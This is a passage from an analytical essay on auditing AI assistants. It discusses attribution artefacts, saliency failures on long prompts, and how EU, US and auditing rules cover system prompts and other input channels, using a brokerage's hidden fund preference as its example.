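The choice of baseline can hide phantom credit entirely. The 17.8% in the first row of the table was measured with a sample of real patients as the baseline. When Kamalov used the average patient instead, the figure was exactly zero, because the substitute was then identical to the baseline and left no difference to score. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to an input that an auditor holds fixed for the same reason. The arithmetic produces this zero whatever the model does, so readers can't interpret a report of "no phantom credit" unless it states the baseline.

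Phantom credit can also carry over into written explanations. Kamalov reports that going from no phantom credit to only phantom credit doubled the odds that a language model would cite a missing test as evidence. A rise of 20 percentage points, which is closer to what the table contains, would raise the odds by about 15%. Naming the missing tests in the prompt had a much larger effect, cutting such citations about twentyfold in the small models.

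### When irrelevant text gets the credit

Text that is present but irrelevant can take credit too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid one sentence in a long passage about other things: the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin". They asked the model for the password, checked that it answered correctly, and applied seven methods that score each token's contribution to that answer. Only three parts of the input should get credit, so they measured

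hit ratio = credit given to the system prompt, the password sentence and the question / all credit

A perfect method would score 1. Irrelevant text received more than half the credit even in the shortest prompts, and more than 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens. Much of that credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

The 90% is better than guessing, since spreading the credit evenly would put 98.5% of it on irrelevant text if 150 of the 10,000 tokens were relevant. Small errors add up over thousands of tokens, while the password sentence has only a few tokens that can receive credit. Still, several methods did little better than an even spread once prompts passed 2,000 tokens. The tests ran mainly on LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so the figures may not carry over to current models. The researchers' own method, which adjusts the model's attention to each token,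 scored 10 to 30 points better.

This matters for the brokerage because real inputs are long. The latest commercial system prompts that Lin and colleagues collected average roughly 7,500 tokens, before any fact sheets are added. Before relying on a heat map of such an input, an auditor should plant an instruction with a known effect, such as ending every answer with an unusual word, and check whether the heat map highlights it. Switching whole channels on and off avoids the problem because the auditor observes the change in the answer instead of adding up thousands of small scores.

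Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to put replacement text exactly where the original stood. When they planted three contradictory passwords, the model favoured whichever came first.

### What existing rules and proposals cover

None of the rules and proposals considered here requires all four steps. Some give auditors access to a channel without requiring them to report what they did with it, and others require an explanation but don't specify what it must cover.

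Brundage and colleagues come closest, with a proposal that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much the auditor took on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies largely on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the first level as a baseline and describe the top two as not yet feasible. They call the brokerage auditor's mistake of judging a whole system from a part of it an "abstraction error". But the proposal concerns the developers of the most advanced models, so a brokerage that rents one would fall outside it. It also has no list of channels, and an auditor could reach a high level of assurance about a company's security without testing a tool definition.

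Lin and colleagues propose a confidential review before release that covers only one channel, the system prompt. Prompts that passed could receive a public certificate, and the others would get a detailed report and advice on what to change. The proposal mentions conflicts of interest among the things to look for, but none of the eight topics in the researchers' own audit specifically covers them. A reviewer using those topics might have to file the brokerage's sentence under truthfulness or manipulation, or let it pass. The review would cover the tool definitions only if the company counted them as part of its prompt.

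Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but for most systems it doesn't require the log to include the system prompt or the retrieved passages. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use that help them interpret the output and, where appropriate, include information about training data. These instructions would help the brokerage more than an outside auditor, since they go to the deployer.

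Neither article applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their systems don't change. It isn't obvious whether a new system prompt would count as a significant change.

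Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in *Article 113*, Holistic AI's copy of the amended provision on dates, because the amendment did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful how much anyone can demand under Article 86 before then.

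The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The phrase "main elements" doesn't guarantee that. A deployer could name the applicant's income as the main element and leave out an instruction to favour one product. A court would then have to decide whether that explanation was enough. The brokerage's customer would probably have no claim either way, because Annex III covers credit scoring and some insurance but not investment recommendations, and because a recommendation is not a decision by the brokerage.

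The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar right under data-protection law in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might suffice. For a system like the brokerage's, that would mean varying the customer's details and keeping everything else fixed, as the first auditor did. Such an explanation could be accurate about the customer's data and still omit the system prompt. But the prompt's instructions could count among the "principles actually applied", in which case the ruling would cover them.

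A US executive order of July 2025 on political neutrality in AI requires companies that sell language models to federal agencies to be open about any ideological judgements built into the models. Companies may meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation, so they can comply without showing the prompt. The order does not cover commercial preferences such as the brokerage's.

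Rules about access are of little use if nobody kept the input. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. As of late 2025, its conventions for generative AI leave the system instructions, input messages and model's replies out of the record unless the developer chooses to include them, because they may be long and contain private data. This default is sensible for privacy, but a brokerage that never changed it would have a log of only when its assistant ran and how many tokens it used, and could not replay the customer's request.

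Financial auditing has the most developed rule on reporting what an auditor could not examine. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence on some point must consider how much the missing evidence could matter. If the possible effect is material but confined to one area, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are sound except for the matter described. If the effect could be both material and pervasive, the auditor declines to give an opinion. An auditor of AI could use the same distinction. Without the system prompt, the auditor cannot determine why the assistant prefers Fund A to Fund B, and should decline to answer that question. The auditor could still report test results, with a qualification, on whether the app ever promises customers a guaranteed return.

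| Rule or proposal | Channels it covers | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Potentially all, including training, but no list | Auditors; the public gets a summary |
| Lin and colleagues | System prompt | Auditors; the public may see a certificate |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Whatever the system logs | Mainly the provider, deployer and authorities |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Some information on inputs and training data | Deployer |
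| AI Act, Article 86 | "Main elements", undefined by channel | Affected person |
| Case C-203/22 | Personal data, wherever it enters; other channels arguable | Affected person; a court or authority if secrets are involved |
| US executive order | System prompt, as one option | Federal agency buying the model |
| OpenTelemetry | Text channels, if the developer opts in | Whoever keeps the log |
| ISA 705 | None by name; any gap in the evidence | Readers of the audit report |

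### Objections

The objection that this is too much work applies only to the second step, testing. Even an auditor who can test nothing but the user's message can list the channels, enter their status and word the conclusion accordingly in an afternoon. Testing can take a lot of work, but less than the number of combinations suggests. Sending 1,600 requests is routine through an API, though it would take 32 hours through a chat product at Wang and colleagues' pace of 150 questions every three hours. An outsider limited to the app can't switch most channels off anyway, so they couldn't run the largest designs.

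Companies may object that the statement would expose trade secrets, but the entry "system prompt: varied" reveals only that the product has a system prompt, as nearly every assistant does. The findings can reveal more, and Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit this. Part of the audit team could read the sensitive text on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice similarly required companies to give disputed secrets to the authority or court, which then decides what to pass on. These measures don't protect a company that wants to hide the finding itself. If the brokerage's secret is that it tells the assistant to favour its more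 expensive fund, a useful report has to disclose that.

The objection that the list has no natural end is harder to answer. Neumann and Singh point out that what counts as one component depends on who is looking. An outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as a single item, while the company running it sees a model, several filters, a queue for human reviewers and a set of customer options. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which nobody can separate out the ingredient that tastes wrong. Two careful auditors could therefore write lists of different lengths for the same assistant.

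A scope statement can divide the system in any way that lets readers find the channel they are worried about. A workable rule is to give a separate row to anything that, as far as the auditor can tell, somebody could change without changing the rest, and to end with a row for whatever else might come between the customer and the model. Since each company usually sees only the components it manages, the brokerage and the model developer could each fill in their own rows. An auditor with more access could later split a row in two without contradicting the earlier statement.

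A completed form can also give false assurance. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and even careful researchers make entries that are too strong. In their table, Wang and colleagues rule out tools as a cause of the gap between API and chat product because the tools were the same in both. But Gemini had no switch for turning off search, so the researchers had only asked the model not to use it. Kamalov used software to check language models' claims about whether each piece of evidence raised or lowered a patient's risk. The software found no errors in a sample of 50 reports, but an annotation drafted by an AI model and confirmed by a physician found such errors, or wrong facts about the patient, in 27 of them.

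Auditors should attach evidence to each entry. For a channel marked "varied", the auditor can keep the exact input from one run with the original content and one with the change. For a channel marked "held fixed", matching fingerprints from the first and last runs would be enough. Brundage and colleagues would go further and set up an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. Even without these checks, a wrong entry is easier to challenge than an omission because readers can see it. For example, a reader who knows that Gemini had no switch can dispute the row about tools.

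Different questions need different tests, so the second step lets the auditor choose what to vary. The brokerage's copywriter, who is interested only in phrasing, should hold the system prompt fixed, while a regulator asking about conflicts of interest should vary it first. A researcher comparing two models may want to remove it. All three can still follow the same reporting standard. The copywriter's result might reach the regulator, who would need one line in a table to see that it addressed a different question.
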